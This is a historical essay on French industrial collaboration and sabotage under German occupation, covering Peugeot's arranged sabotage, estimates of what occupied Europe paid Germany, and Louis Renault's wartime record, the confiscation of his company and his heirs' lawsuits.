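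It is less clear how freely Peugeot agreed. Foot wrote in 1966 that Rée had threatened another raid if the management refused. Rée was more guarded, and Lessmann leaves the question open. According to WW2 Today, the threat of bombing was often enough to "persuade" the most reluctant managements at other factories. An owner who expected the bombers to return could save most of his plant, and his neighbours' lives, by giving up a few compressors. The sabotage harmed German production whether or not Peugeot agreed freely.

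On 23 March 1944 the Germans arrested four serving or recently retired Peugeot directors and the head of the company's liaison office with the occupier. They deported several managers to concentration camps, where two of them, Henry and Jean Margaine, died. Lessmann thinks the Germans took these men more or less as hostages to stop further sabotage and strikes, so their arrest does not prove that each of them had taken part.

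### Slowdowns by workers

Workers caused some of Germany's production losses at Sochaux. They struck for a day early in 1943, when the Germans planned to take several hundred more of them. On 11 November, the anniversary of the 1918 armistice, the entire workforce stopped work. They stopped for an hour in December after the Germans banned cycling after dark, which most of them relied on to get home. About half of them struck in March 1944, after the arrest of eight workers. Some workers also stayed at home after air raids or hid on farms to avoid deportation, sometimes with the company's help.

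A manager could let slow work go unpunished and cite it to the Germans as the reason for a late delivery, though he could hardly take credit for a strike. Outsiders did much of the physical damage. Chemins de mémoire, a French government history site, attributes most sabotage to organised networks and reports that it increased markedly in 1943, from an average of 60 acts a month in 1942. Sabotage at a factory is therefore evidence about its manager only if other evidence connects him with the saboteurs, as at Sochaux.

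### Conviction or insurance

The date of an act affects what it reveals about motive. In 1941 a manager who hindered the Germans took a risk for a cause that seemed lost. After the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, and still more after the German defeat at Stalingrad, hindering them remained dangerous but could also protect him if the Allies won. Peugeot began to stall in May 1942, before either event, which counts somewhat in its favour. However, British bombers had hit Renault two months earlier, and a carmaker might have avoided conspicuous military work simply for fear of being bombed. In August 1943 Peugeot asked permission to build 1,000 extra trucks. The Germans took this as preparation for peacetime, but a firm whose only aim was to deprive them of vehicles would be unlikely to make such a request.

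A late change of side could still be sincere. By 1943 managers had seen the Germans deport their workers and occupy the whole of France, and some may have come to reject work they had accepted in 1940. Jacques Foccart, later a close confidant of Charles de Gaulle, was still doing business with the Organisation Todt when he started to build a resistance network in the autumn of 1943. He went underground and became a leader of the Resistance in Normandy, for which he received the Resistance Medal. Given the date, he may have acted partly from self-interest, but there were safer ways to protect himself in case Germany lost.

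Lemmes uses Foccart to show that one person could collaborate and resist at the same time. He also finds that company heads who joined the Resistance usually did so as individuals, without involving their firms. A manager's record in the Resistance is therefore weak evidence that his factory delivered late.

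## Whether occupied industry paid for Germany

Slow work and sabotage reduced what Germany received from the occupied countries, but the deliveries were still very large. Whether the conquest paid is a harder question. The Germans had to defeat these countries and then hold them down, and they gave up what they could have had by ordinary trade. As a sum:

*net gain = value taken − cost of conquest − cost of control − lost gains from trade*

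Historians have concentrated on measuring the value Germany took. This is easily overstated because the same goods can appear several times in the records. Suppose that in one year the Germans draw 100 million francs from an occupied country's central bank, and spend 60 million on trucks and 40 million on their garrison. German companies import another 50 million francs' worth of goods through clearing, while Germany sends back 20 million, leaving 30 million unpaid. German troops also seize machines worth 10 million. Germany has then taken 100 + 30 + 10, or 140 million francs. Adding the trucks to the central bank money that paid for them, and counting all the clearing exports instead of only the unpaid part, would give 220 million.

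If the garrison was there only to control the country, its cost of 40 million must be subtracted, leaving 100 million. In peacetime Germany could have bought the same 50 million of imports with 50 million of its own exports, so the gain it lost was only the difference between what the imports were worth to it and their price.

### What France paid

The best annual figures are for France. White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy* compares French payments with the country's annual gross domestic product (GDP).

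| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The figures for the first and last years are misleading because the occupation covered only part of each. Germany took the 1940 sum in roughly half a year, during which France produced about 210 billion francs of output, so the share was already close to 40 percent. The 1943 peak of 55.5 percent is probably too high because official GDP leaves out the black market. If the black market added 20 percent to output, the share would be about 46 percent.

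The payments for all five years came to 111 percent of French GDP in 1939, measured in prewar prices. Goods the Germans seized without payment, most of them in 1940, brought the total to 147 percent. By comparison, the reparations imposed on Germany after the First World War came to 83 percent of one year's German GDP. German negotiators cited those reparations to justify their demands on France, though Germany never paid them in full.

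France spent 251 percent of its prewar GDP on the First World War, according to Occhino and colleagues. In proportion to its economy, occupied France therefore gave Germany a little under half of what it had spent on its own defence in that war, over a similar length of time.

The same economists estimated what the payments cost the French population. A country that can borrow abroad can spread a large bill over many years. If it keeps the debt at a constant share of GDP, the yearly cost as a share of GDP is (*r* − *n*)*D* / (1 + *n*)*Y*, where *D* is the debt, *Y* is GDP, *r* is the interest rate and *n* is the growth rate. With a debt of 111 percent of GDP, interest of 4.4 percent and growth of 2 percent, this gives 0.024 × 1.11 / 1.02, or about 2.6 percent of GDP a year.

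Because Vichy could not borrow abroad, Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2008), in *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?*, built a model in which the government raises the money at home while households decide how much to work, spend and save. They found that the payments alone required a 16 percent cut in consumption for twenty years. The labour draft and the controls on wages and prices added to the burden. The three economists call their results lower bounds because the model assumes that markets otherwise work perfectly.

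These are estimates of French losses, and Germany gained less than France lost. A skilled toolmaker drafted to sweep floors in Bremen, for example, would have produced less for Germany than he had in France.

### Estimates for occupied Europe

Occhino and colleagues cite Alan Milward's estimate that revenue from the occupied countries over the whole war equalled 40 percent of what Germany raised in taxes at home. France supplied 42 percent of the occupation revenue, or about 17 marks for every 100 that German taxpayers paid.

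Klemann's chapter in *The Economics of the Second World War*, edited by Broadberry and Harrison, is based on a book he wrote with the historian Sergei Kudryashov. He puts the contribution of all the occupied countries up to the end of 1944 at 93.6 billion marks, about four-fifths of it from Western Europe. Adding unpaid booty and forced labour raises the total to 118.2 billion, or 28.6 percent of what the war cost Germany. This is closer to Milward's estimate than it looks, because Germany paid for much of the war by borrowing, so any given sum is a larger share of its taxes than of its spending.

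Adam Tooze estimated that occupied Europe paid a quarter of Germany's war costs, and Scherner and White, in *Paying for Hitler's War*, accept a range of a quarter to a third. Götz Aly put the share at 70 percent, but Klemann considers his work closer to left-wing journalism than to scholarship.

Forced labour is the hardest item to price. Scherner and White cite an estimate from Klemann and Kudryashov's book that foreign workers' labour in Germany was worth about 10 percent of German war spending. Yet Klemann's total leaves only about 6 percent for labour and booty together. The higher figure may include the wages and upkeep that Germany had to provide.

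Jonas Scherner, who has also tracked goods rather than payments, found that occupied Europe made far more weapons and other supplies for Germany, and over a longer period, than earlier historians had thought. Scherner and White estimate that countries under German occupation or influence produced or paid for a quarter to a third of munitions and materials. This figure includes Germany's allies, so the share of the occupied countries alone was smaller. Scherner and White judge that Germany could not have fought a long war on several fronts without these supplies. Scherner and Marcel Boldorf also showed that a considerable part of the French occupation levy went to the war against the Soviet Union.

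### What industry delivered

The levy also paid for food, building workers and the upkeep of German troops, so these totals do not measure industry's contribution. Imlay cites Radtke-Delacor's calculation that 34 percent of French production went to Germany in the first half of 1942, 40 percent in the second half of 1943 and 45 to 50 percent in early 1944. Lemmes gives a lower figure of a third of industrial output on the eve of the Allied landings. Both could be right only if deliveries fell sharply within a few months, so the two figures probably measure different things.

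As a rough check, these estimates can be compared with figures for the zones. Lemmes found that Germany took half of northern output, and in 1943 the north accounted for 72 percent of French output and 93 percent of deliveries to Germany. If his finding is right and the north still had those shares, about 39 percent of national output went to Germany. That is between his estimate for the whole country and Radtke-Delacor's.

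France was the most important industrial supplier in occupied Europe. In the last two years of the occupation, it provided about 40 percent of the industrial goods Germany obtained from the occupied countries.

Scherner and White put the share at between a third and a half of industrial output in the Netherlands, as in France, but at only about a tenth of production in Denmark. They attribute such differences among the richer countries to politics. Germany treated Denmark comparatively mildly and left its government in place until 1943. Danish firms still made good profits from the occupation, which did not fit the postwar picture of general suffering.

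Industry accounts for less of the money than these shares might suggest. By Lemmes's figures, French firms delivered about 6 billion marks' worth of goods on German orders in four years. Over the same period, France paid Germany 862.5 billion francs, or about 43 billion marks at the official rate. Even if the order figure misses many direct purchases, most of the levy must have been spent on other things.

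### Liberman's argument

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman made the best-known case that conquering an industrial society can be profitable. He argued that ruthless invaders can exploit such societies by repressing opposition and compelling the defeated to collaborate. Many scholars had assumed that modern nationalism would make an occupied country ungovernable, and that the occupier would spend more on holding it than it could extract. Besides German-occupied Western Europe, Liberman studied occupied Belgium in the First World War, the Ruhr in 1923–1924, the Japanese empire and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe.

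On this view, economic development makes a country easier to exploit. A farmer can feed his family for some time without dealing with the authorities, but a fitter in Lille needs a wage, a ration card and coal, and his employer needs steel, electricity and customers. An occupier who controls a few offices and railway yards can withhold all of these. Most people will then work to support themselves, whatever they think of the occupier.

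In *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a critical review of Liberman's book, Alex Danchev reports Liberman's overall estimate that "a surly vassal is worth about half a committed ally". The French figures fit this estimate well, since occupied France gave Germany, proportionally, 44 percent of what France had spent on its own war effort in the First World War.

Klemann starts from similar numbers but calls the exploitation of Europe a failure. Before the war the Western European economies together were 86 percent as large as Germany's, and he calculates that they should have supplied around 40 percent of what Germany needed. Their payments of about 76 billion marks covered only some 18 percent of the war's cost, though that figure leaves out booty and labour taken from the West. He and Liberman disagree mainly about the standard. Klemann compares the occupied countries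 with Germany, whereas Liberman is answering people who expected conquest to yield little or nothing.

Klemann's regional figures also make it possible to test whether richer countries were easier to exploit.

| Region | Income per head in 1938 (1990 dollars) | Payments per head (marks) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Western Europe | 4,593 | 1,170 |
| Balkans | 1,563 | 420 |
| Eastern Europe | 2,161 | 90 |

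Western Europe paid thirteen times as much per head as Eastern Europe, although its income was only about twice as high. This supports Liberman, but less than it seems, because in the East the Germans took much of what they wanted as plunder and forced labour, which the table omits, and fighting and Nazi racial policy destroyed much of the rest. The Balkans were poorer still, yet they paid about as large a share of their income as the West. This comparison is approximate, because the Balkan income figure covers a larger area than the payments do, but it suggests that how the Germans treated a country mattered at least as much as how developed it was.

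Countries with willing governments did not always pay more. France had a willing government but paid 955 marks per head, compared with 1,667 in the Netherlands and 2,379 in Norway, where German commissioners ruled. According to Klemann, if France had paid at the Dutch rate, Germany would have received another 30 billion marks, and occupied Europe's share of the war's cost would have risen to 36 percent. But part of Norway's money went to a German garrison that was unusually large for the country's small population, so high payments per head did not always mean a high net gain for Germany.

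### Coal, inflation and lost trade

The early boom extended beyond the Netherlands. In 1941 the Western European economies reached full employment for the first time since 1929, and profits and investment rose. By that autumn these economies were running short of coal and raw materials. White reports that French GDP was 25 percent below its prewar level by 1943 and 47 percent below it by 1944, although counting black-market activity would make the fall somewhat smaller.

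Klemann attributes the disappointing French deliveries to shortages of coal and raw materials rather than sabotage. French production of both fell, and the Nazi leadership would not send France supplies that Germany also needed, even though French factories could have turned them into goods for the German army. When the factories delivered too little, the more fanatical Nazis pressed to take their workers instead. For every worker the Germans took from Western Europe, two went into hiding. Klemann concludes that the occupied economies lost far more from the labour drafts than Germany gained.

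This account is compatible with Liberman's main point. According to Occhino and colleagues, he too attributed the economic decline to a shortage of raw materials, not to resistance. But such shortages limit how far an occupier can exploit people's need to earn a living. A manager eager for German work still could not run a furnace without coal, and by conquering Western Europe, the Germans had cut it off from its overseas suppliers. The loss of this trade reduced what the occupied countries could make, both for themselves and for Germany.

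Inflation built up more slowly. Vichy held it back by selling bonds, but this added to the public debt, which rose from 98 percent of GDP in 1939 to 216 percent in 1944. White calculates that the modest balanced budget Vichy wanted could have supported a debt of only about 86 percent of GDP. Reducing the debt to that level over twenty years would have cost about a fifth of French consumption every year.

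Liberman thought that occupied Europe might have gone on working for the Nazis indefinitely without Allied intervention. It could hardly have done so on the terms of 1943. Germany could have let inflation wipe out the French debt, as happened after the liberation, but savers would then have been reluctant to buy more bonds. Occhino and his co-authors, as quoted by The Wilson Quarterly (2008), conclude that French payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact". Germany would have had to demand less during a long occupation, but it could still have profited.

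### Could Germany have done better by trading?

Germany could not have obtained this much through ordinary trade, because no trading partner would have handed over a third of its national income for claims it could not spend. The neutral countries are a better guide to what Germany could have had without conquest. In Broadberry and Harrison's volume, Eric Golson describes how Sweden, Switzerland, Spain and Portugal offered the warring powers goods, services, labour and credit to protect their independence. Germany did not have to conquer or garrison these countries, but they could bargain, and they could demand more when the war turned against Germany.

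The answer changes if occupation is compared with peace. Danchev objects that Liberman counts only what the occupier gains from the occupied country and what it spends there. That leaves out the coalition that German aggression brought together, which had greater resources than Germany and its empire combined, and Germany's eventual defeat and division. Liberman acknowledges these consequences, so the two disagree mostly about what "pay" should cover. Danchev's wider definition is right for judging Hitler's decision to go to war, but Liberman's is more useful for judging what the firms did, because they helped Germany to fight on whether or not the war was a mistake.

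### The cost of control

The initial conquest cost Germany little by the standards of the war. The campaign in the west lasted six weeks, and Germany captured French military equipment worth about 52 billion prewar francs, roughly an eighth of France's annual GDP.

Administering occupied France cost very little compared with what France paid Germany, which was about 13.7 billion marks in 1943 at the official exchange rate. At 10,000 marks a year each, the roughly 1,500 German administrators in the occupied zone would have cost 15 million marks, about a tenth of one percent of the French payments.

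Troops cost far more, but it is hard to say how many of them to count. White argues that Pétain's willingness to collaborate kept the population passive, so Germany needed few soldiers to control France. Most of the divisions there in 1943 and 1944 were waiting for an Allied landing. But Germany had a French coast to defend only because it had conquered France, so a strict accounting would include at least some of the Atlantic Wall in the cost of the conquest.

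By leaving local managers in charge, Germany avoided sending people it could not spare. Its civilian workforce shrank from 39 million in 1939 to 29 million in 1944 as the army called men up. Scherner and White cite a figure that half of the French workforce was employed in the German war effort by 1943, which is about 7 million people on White's estimate of about 14 million in productive work. Even one German supervisor for every hundred of these workers would have required 70,000 people, nearly fifty times the number of German administrators in the occupied zone. These supervisors would not have known the machines, the suppliers or the workers, and many would not have spoken French.

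Only part of this saving came from managers who were eager to help. Many would have stayed at their posts reluctantly, out of fear for their plant or staff, and the Germans would still have had their services. But some managers went looking for orders, found coal on the black market and suggested what their factories could make. German inspectors could not easily have obtained this kind of help by threats.

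The saving also depended on how many firms cooperated. When one firm's managers refused to make arms, as at Fabrique Nationale in Belgium, the Germans could send in an administrator, but they could not have done so in thousands of factories at once.

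## Renault from its first German orders to nationalisation

At Renault, France's largest industrial group, the Germans left most of the French managers in place but sent in their own supervisors. The company employed about 40,000 people in 1939, and Louis Renault, who was 63 when France fell, owned almost all of the shares. After the liberation the state took the company from his family. Jolly and Saltmarsh (2011) report in *To Restore Reputation of a Renault Founder, Family Goes to Court* that it was the only company nationalised between 1944 and 1948 whose main owner received nothing.

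Louis Renault was known as a patriot because of the light tank his company had built in the First World War. When Germany attacked in 1940, the French government sent him to the United States to seek help with tank production. On 11 June, three days before German troops entered Paris, he met President Roosevelt, as United Press reported in *Roosevelt Talks to Renault*. He also met the Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau. According to the record in the Franklin D. Roosevelt Library, he said he had come "only as a manufacturer". The armistice was in force by the time he returned to France.

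The website louisrenault.com reproduces both documents. It presents the family's case, as does the historian Laurent Dingli, who has written a biography of Renault and is married to one of his granddaughters. The American mission is good evidence that Renault worked for a French victory until the defeat, but weak evidence of what he was prepared to do afterwards.

### Tanks and trucks

On 10 July 1940 Colonel Thoenissen told the French carmakers, assembled in the parliament building in Paris, that Germany had no objection to their resuming peacetime production. By the end of August, Lessmann writes, the Germans allowed Renault to build only trucks. A French Sénat report from the 1989–1990 session dates German control of the factories to August 1940.

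The Germans also wanted the company to repair tanks for their army. Louis Renault's critics say he agreed, while his defenders say the Germans simply took over the workshops. According to Jolly and Saltmarsh, the Germans ran the tank unit directly. French managers kept the car and aircraft units, under the supervision of Daimler-Benz executives. Louis Renault was therefore probably not responsible for the daily work on tanks, but this does not settle whether he had consented to it beforehand.

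The dispute over tanks was still going on seventy years later. In July 2010 Louis Renault's grandchildren went to court and forced the memorial centre at Oradour, a village where the SS had massacred the inhabitants, to take down a photograph of Renault with Hitler. The caption said that Renault had built tanks for the German army, which overstated the company's role if it only repaired them. But Renault's claim that he had prevented the production of tanks or armaments, repeated in The National's *Nazi collaborator or scapegoat?*, is also hard to accept. Lessmann found that the company made track links for German tanks in considerable numbers, and these had no civilian use.

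According to Lessmann, the group's aircraft company, Caudron-Renault, was among the arms manufacturers that quickly sought German orders after the armistice. French military contracts had stopped suddenly, and these firms wanted to keep their factories running, earn money for new equipment and learn from German technology. They also feared mass unemployment.

Renault's main product for the Germans was a three-ton truck. *L'aventure industrielle de la 4 CV*, a history of the company's first popular postwar car, notes that the business had never really recovered from the crisis of the 1930s, and that Louis Renault was thinking from the start of the occupation of moving somewhat further into commercial vehicles. German demand therefore partly suited his plans, although he had few alternatives because the company could not build cars.

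### Bombing and the last years of the occupation

British bombers attacked Renault's main works at Billancourt, on the edge of Paris, on the night of 3 March 1942, and American bombers followed in April 1943. The raids killed hundreds of people in the surrounding streets, but Renault kept the plant running. In the summer of 1943, after a heavy raid on the Continental tyre works in Hanover, the Germans had Renault make tyres for them too, because it already produced its own.

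Louis Renault ran the company personally until late 1942, when he developed aphasia and could no longer speak or write. After that he was hardly in charge, so much of the responsibility for what the company did in 1943 and 1944 must lie with his managers.

During the war the company also secretly developed a small car, the 4CV. Like Peugeot's request to build extra trucks in 1943, the project suggests that the company was preparing for peacetime. It used engineers whom the Germans might have put to other work, but its potential benefit to Renault far outweighed that loss. According to the Swiss car magazine Zwischengas, half of the factory buildings were in ruins at the liberation.

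### Output beside Citroën and Peugeot

Lessmann gives deliveries to Germany by year for the whole French car industry, and output by firm for the occupation as a whole.

| Year | Vehicles built in France | Delivered to the Germans | German share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1940, from July | 12,831 | 10,199 | 79% |
| 1941 | 55,415 | 43,398 | 78% |
| 1942 | 43,006 | 38,957 | 91% |
| 1943 | 18,995 | 17,457 | 92% |
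| 1944, to August | 8,109 | 7,459 | 92% |

The deliveries by firm in the next table come from Robert Aron's 1974 history of the purges. He used a different count from Lessmann's, so the last two columns do not match exactly.

| Firm | Output, October 1938 to September 1939 | Output, July 1940 to August 1944 | Delivered to the Germans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Renault | 61,031 | 34,270 | 32,887 |
| Citroën | 71,249 | 37,190 | 32,248 |
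| Peugeot | 54,443 | 27,415 | not given |

In fifty months of occupation, Renault built 56 percent as many vehicles as in the last year before the fighting, compared with 52 percent for Citroën and 50 percent for Peugeot. Renault had been by far the largest truck producer of the three, and the Germans wanted trucks, which can explain its small lead without any special zeal. By Aron's count, Renault sent 95 percent of its vehicles to the Germans and Citroën 94 percent.

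Renault is often said to have built 34,232 vehicles for Germany, a figure that appears to come from the company's own defence. After the war its managers said they had deliberately slowed production and delivered 7,677 fewer vehicles than the 41,909 the Germans had demanded, which leaves exactly 34,232. That is only 38 below Lessmann's figure for Renault's total output, which includes vehicles for French customers. The usual figure for Germany is therefore probably Renault's total output, and the true one was nearer 33,000.

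These numbers are weak evidence of a slowdown. A shortfall of 7,677 means Renault met 82 percent of its target, whereas French industry as a whole delivered just over half the value of its German contracts up to the end of 1943, according to the figures Imlay cites. The two air raids could account for much of the gap. The trade union confederation, the CGT, accepted that there had been a go-slow but said the workers, not the management, had organised it.

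The National also reports that historians have found evidence of sabotaged engines that seized up on the Eastern Front, but it does not identify the historians or the evidence. In a more detailed version of the story, the factory marked its dipsticks so that drivers ran the engines with too little oil. The German army had lost 100,000 motor vehicles in the East by the end of 1941, so a broken Renault engine there is weak evidence of sabotage in Billancourt.

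### "Give them the butter"

When the French authorities arrested him, Renault said that he had kept his factories open at Vichy's request, to prevent the Germans from taking the equipment and to save the workers from deportation. Writers usually sum up this defence with his supposed remark that one should give the Germans the butter or they would take the cows. Samuel (2011) writes in *The Daily Telegraph* that Renault "was heard to remark" this; in *The National*'s version, he said it to a friend. Neither account names the listener. The earliest source to which the remark can be traced with any confidence is Anthony Rhodes's 1969 biography, published 25 years after Renault's death. The remark may be genuine, but it is not reliable evidence of what he thought in 1940.

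The defence deserves to be taken seriously. Patrick Fridenson, a business historian who wrote a book on Renault, told Jolly and Saltmarsh that Renault could have lost everything he owned by resisting. The German scholar Monika Ostler Riess, who used both French and German sources, found no evidence that he had collaborated more than his peers. In January 1945, the British trade magazine Commercial Motor made a similar case for French manufacturers in general, writing that they had wanted to keep their skilled workers and avoid a total German takeover.

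Louis Renault was at real risk of losing control of his plant. The Germans already ran one of its units and had supervisors in the others, and in Belgium they put their own administrator into Fabrique Nationale, which had refused to make arms for them. They were less likely to move the factory to Germany, as Renault's defenders maintain they would have done, because Germany needed trucks quickly and moving a plant of that size would have stopped production for months.

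The argument that Renault protected its workers is even weaker for the early years. The claim that it saved 40,000 people from deportation assumes that the Germans would have taken nearly all of its prewar workforce. The large-scale labour draft began only in 1942, so it can hardly explain the decisions of 1940. Even then, German orders did not reliably protect a factory from the draft before September 1943.

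If Renault had refused and the Germans had taken over Billancourt, they would probably still have got trucks from it, though perhaps fewer, and the workers would have had a German employer. Only Renault himself was certain to lose. Riess similarly says that he was trying to save what he had built.

Citroën delivered almost the same number of vehicles as Renault under the same pressure, which supports the defence in one respect. The comparison with Peugeot is harder for the defence, because Peugeot arranged sabotage with a British agent and still kept its plant, although the Germans deported several of its managers. The historian Denis Peschanski, quoted by Worldcrunch, says that Peugeot and Michelin established links with the Allies and the Resistance, "something Renault definitely did not do". But Peugeot's sabotage began in November 1943, a year after Louis Renault had lost the power of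 speech, so it is a fair standard for judging his managers but a doubtful one for judging him.

Annie Lacroix-Riz, a historian and one of Renault's harshest critics, told Samuel that the French carmakers were "entirely mobilised in the service of the German war economy". The delivery figures support this for the industry as a whole from 1942, but they do not separate Renault from Citroën or show how willing either company was. She also says that the Renault group financed the French extreme right before the war. If true, this would be evidence of Louis Renault's domestic politics, but Jolly and Saltmarsh write that nobody has shown that he sympathised with Nazi aims. *Life* magazine therefore seems to have been wrong to call him a "notorious Paris collaborationist" in 1942.

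Louis Renault's granddaughter, Hélène Renault-Dingli, insisted to Samuel that he "never collaborated". Her defence goes too far. Caudron-Renault sought orders at least partly by choice, and the group worked for Germany on a scale not easily explained by the need to survive. By Lemmes's definition of economic collaboration, Renault's company and its main competitors all collaborated.

### Arrest and death

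Louis Renault gave himself up about three weeks after the liberation of Paris, on condition that he would not go to prison before he was charged. The authorities still arrested him on 22 September 1944 and held him at Fresnes prison, south of Paris. He denied that his company had received 120 million dollars from the Germans for war materials. He was already seriously ill, and on 5 October the authorities moved him to a psychiatric hospital. Four days later, at his family's request, they moved him to a private clinic in Paris, where he died on 24 October without standing trial.

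The official report gave the cause of death as uraemia, a result of kidney failure. There was no autopsy at the time. In 1956 his widow, Christiane, said that guards had beaten him to death. She cited an X-ray showing a fractured vertebra and a nun who had reportedly seen a jailer hit him. Investigators exhumed the body. Jolly and Saltmarsh conclude that the family has no proof of murder. Ill-treatment in prison remains possible, and the records of his stay at Fresnes were later found to be missing.

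### The ordinance of January 1945

The state had taken charge of the factories before Louis Renault died. According to Zwischengas, Pierre Lefaucheux, an engineer and Resistance organiser, was appointed provisional head of the company on 4 October 1944, before there was any law to nationalise it.

A confidential French telegram, sent from Paris to Ottawa on 19 November and intercepted by Canadian codebreakers, explains why the government decided to confiscate Renault's company (Canadian Vichy Intercepts, *Reel 17425*, 1944). The government had at first meant to requisition the factories only until a court had decided Renault's case, but his death ended the prosecution, so ministers decided on confiscation themselves. The telegram calls this "essentially a penal sanction" and argues that any conviction would naturally have led to it. It defends penalising the company on the grounds that Renault's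 private fortune and his business were in practice the same thing.

The ordinance, issued by the government on 16 January 1945, dissolved the company and transferred all its assets and debts to the state with effect from 1 January. Renault had owned 96.8 percent of the shares, according to Worldcrunch, and his widow and son got nothing for them, although no court had found him guilty. His heirs kept his large personal fortune. The other shareholders, mostly relatives and senior managers, eventually received compensation. The November telegram had included this possibility for independent shareholders who could show that they had no part in what Renault was accused of.

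### Why Renault?

Output cannot explain why the state kept Renault but did not nationalise Citroën. Samuel reports the family's view that de Gaulle needed a prominent scapegoat to placate the Communists. Louis Renault was an easy target. He had dismissed 2,000 union members after a labour dispute in 1938, had been photographed with Hitler at the Berlin motor show, and had no friends among the Gaullists and Communists who were taking power. In a story Aron tells, a Gaullist asked for his support and Renault replied that he did not know de Gaulle. The owners of Peugeot and Citroën, by contrast, were seen as patriots. Citroën had belonged to Michelin since the mid-1930s, so Michelin's contacts with the Resistance, which Peschanski mentions, may help explain why Citroën escaped nationalisation.

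Ownership also mattered. The telegram assured French diplomats that the measure would not rob savers or set a precedent, which was more credible for a company with one dominant owner than for one with thousands of shareholders.

Fridenson attributes about half of the government's case for nationalisation to a wish to modernise French industry. Officials complained that Renault, unlike manufacturers in Germany and the United States, was not making cars for ordinary people. The ordinance's statement of reasons, quoted in a Sénat document from the 1969–1970 session, says that punishment was not the only aim. Bernard Chenot, a senior jurist, objected that the state could have punished Louis Renault in a thousand ways without becoming a car dealer. The Sénat document answers that the state might have wanted a model firm in an important industry. *Nationalization as a prelude to reinvention*, a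 conference paper on the company's later history, argues that nationalisation changed what Renault built and how it was run. That supports Fridenson's account of the result, though officials in 1945 could not have known what the result would be.

The timing of Renault's death may have mattered as much as any of these motives. The state also took over the truck maker Berliet, whose founder said at his trial that he had delivered only 2,239 vehicles to the Germans, far fewer than Renault. Marius Berliet lived until 1949 and fought the proceedings, and his family got the firm back. The historian Robert Paxton suggests that Renault's family might also have recovered its firm if he had lived as long. The heirs' lawyer, Thierry Lévy, told Sage (2011) that no other company had suffered such treatment, even where managers were found guilty. This seems to be true of permanent confiscation.

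### The heirs' lawsuit

Louis Renault's son, Jean-Louis, tried twice to challenge the confiscation. In 1954 a judge told him and his mother that the court could not examine the government's decision. Jean-Louis then asked the state for a symbolic one franc in damages. A Paris administrative court rejected his request in 1959 because claims against the state lapsed after four years, and the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, agreed in 1961.

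A reform that took effect in March 2010 allowed people involved in a lawsuit to challenge the constitutionality of an existing law. On 9 May 2011 seven grandchildren sued the state in a Paris civil court. They asked for one euro for moral harm and for an expert to value their loss, which Lévy put at more than 100 million euros. Lévy argued that the state could not confiscate a man's property as punishment without first trying him, so the case did not depend on whether Renault had collaborated.

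The civil courts never reached that argument. The family first had to show that the confiscation was a *voie de fait*, an official act so far outside the law that a civil court may judge it. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 21 novembre 2012* (2012), the ordinance had the force of a statute, so the officials who carried it out had acted under the law. The court upheld a ruling of January 2012 that the case did not belong in the civil courts. The CGT metalworkers' federation, a federation of former deportees and an association formed to defend the ordinance had joined the suit to oppose the heirs. The association welcomed the decision in Esprit de Résistance's *Affaire « petits-enfants de Louis Renault contre l'Etat »* (2012). According to a headline on the communist website Initiative communiste, the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, also found against the heirs.

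The grandchildren turned to the administrative courts and lost there in 2014 and 2015. The Conseil d'État ended the French proceedings on 4 May 2016, holding in *Mme A... et autres* that any claim dated from 1945 and had expired after four years. The heirs objected that nobody could have challenged the ordinance's constitutionality in court before 2010, but the judges did not accept that this extended the deadline. They also refused to test the time limit against the Constitution of 1958, because the claim had expired before that constitution existed. No court in the heirs' suit ruled on whether Louis Renault had collaborated or whether the state had been entitled to punish him after his death.

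## Postwar prosecution in France, Belgium and the Netherlands

Louis Renault argued that he had kept his factories open to save his machines and his workers, but he died before his trial, so no criminal court considered the argument. Other manufacturers in all three countries made much the same argument after the liberation. Dutch judges nearly always rejected it, but few of the people who could have made it stood trial. Belgian prosecutors sent about one in 26 economic cases to court, and in the Netherlands about one in 50 reached court.

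### Courts, purge commissions and confiscated profits in France

A French businessman could face criminal charges, a professional purge and a demand for his wartime profits, all for the same deliveries to the Germans. The criminal cases went to the *cours de justice*, special courts for collaborators that the provisional government created in 1944. These courts relied mainly on Article 75 of the penal code, which set the death penalty for dealing with a foreign power in wartime in order to further its undertakings against France. This intent was hard to prove against a manufacturer, who could answer that he had wanted to keep his business running and that Vichy had approved the order.

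In 1946 Walter-Jean Ganshof van der Meersch, the chief military prosecutor in Belgium, defended his policy of prosecuting more strictly than France did. Luyten reports that he argued that French criminal law made prosecution more difficult and, above all, that the French government had encouraged economic collaboration, whereas the Belgian government in London had urged restraint. He was right about Vichy but only partly right about London, since finance minister Gutt had privately agreed with much of Galopin's reasoning in 1941.

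The *cours de justice* tried every kind of collaborator, so their totals reveal little about business collaboration. The whole French purge led to about 40,000 prison and hard labour sentences, according to figures by the historian Marc Bergère reproduced by the Académie de Rennes, a regional education authority.

In October 1944 the French government also set up purge bodies for companies, headed by the national interprofessional purge commission (CNIE). They could remove people from their posts but not imprison them. Luyten notes that people from the business world helped to judge their peers, and that employees could also come before the commission. In early 1947 it dealt with a foreman and a shorthand typist from the metal industry.

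The confiscation of illicit profits reached far more people. Under an ordinance of 18 October 1944, special committees could confiscate money made from trade with the enemy or on the black market, and add a fine. Bergère counts 123,000 summonses to appear before them. Notes on one of his lectures, published by the Académie de Nantes, compare the procedure to a tax reassessment and call it the most effective form of economic purge. A committee had to establish how much someone had earned and from whom, which was easier than proving that he had wanted Germany to win.

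Confiscating illicit profits in France was difficult. *Traitors, Trafiquants, and the Confiscation of 'Illicit Profits' in France, 1944–1950* (Mouré and Grenard, 2008) examines the policy, which most earlier writers had dismissed as a complete failure. Pierre Mendès France, the minister for the national economy, warned the cabinet in November 1944 that most profiteers would escape unless the state took a census of private fortunes, because their dealings had left no trace. The government took no census. In 1946 the confiscation committees had about 1,800 investigators, more than half of them part-time, with nearly 70 summonses per investigator.

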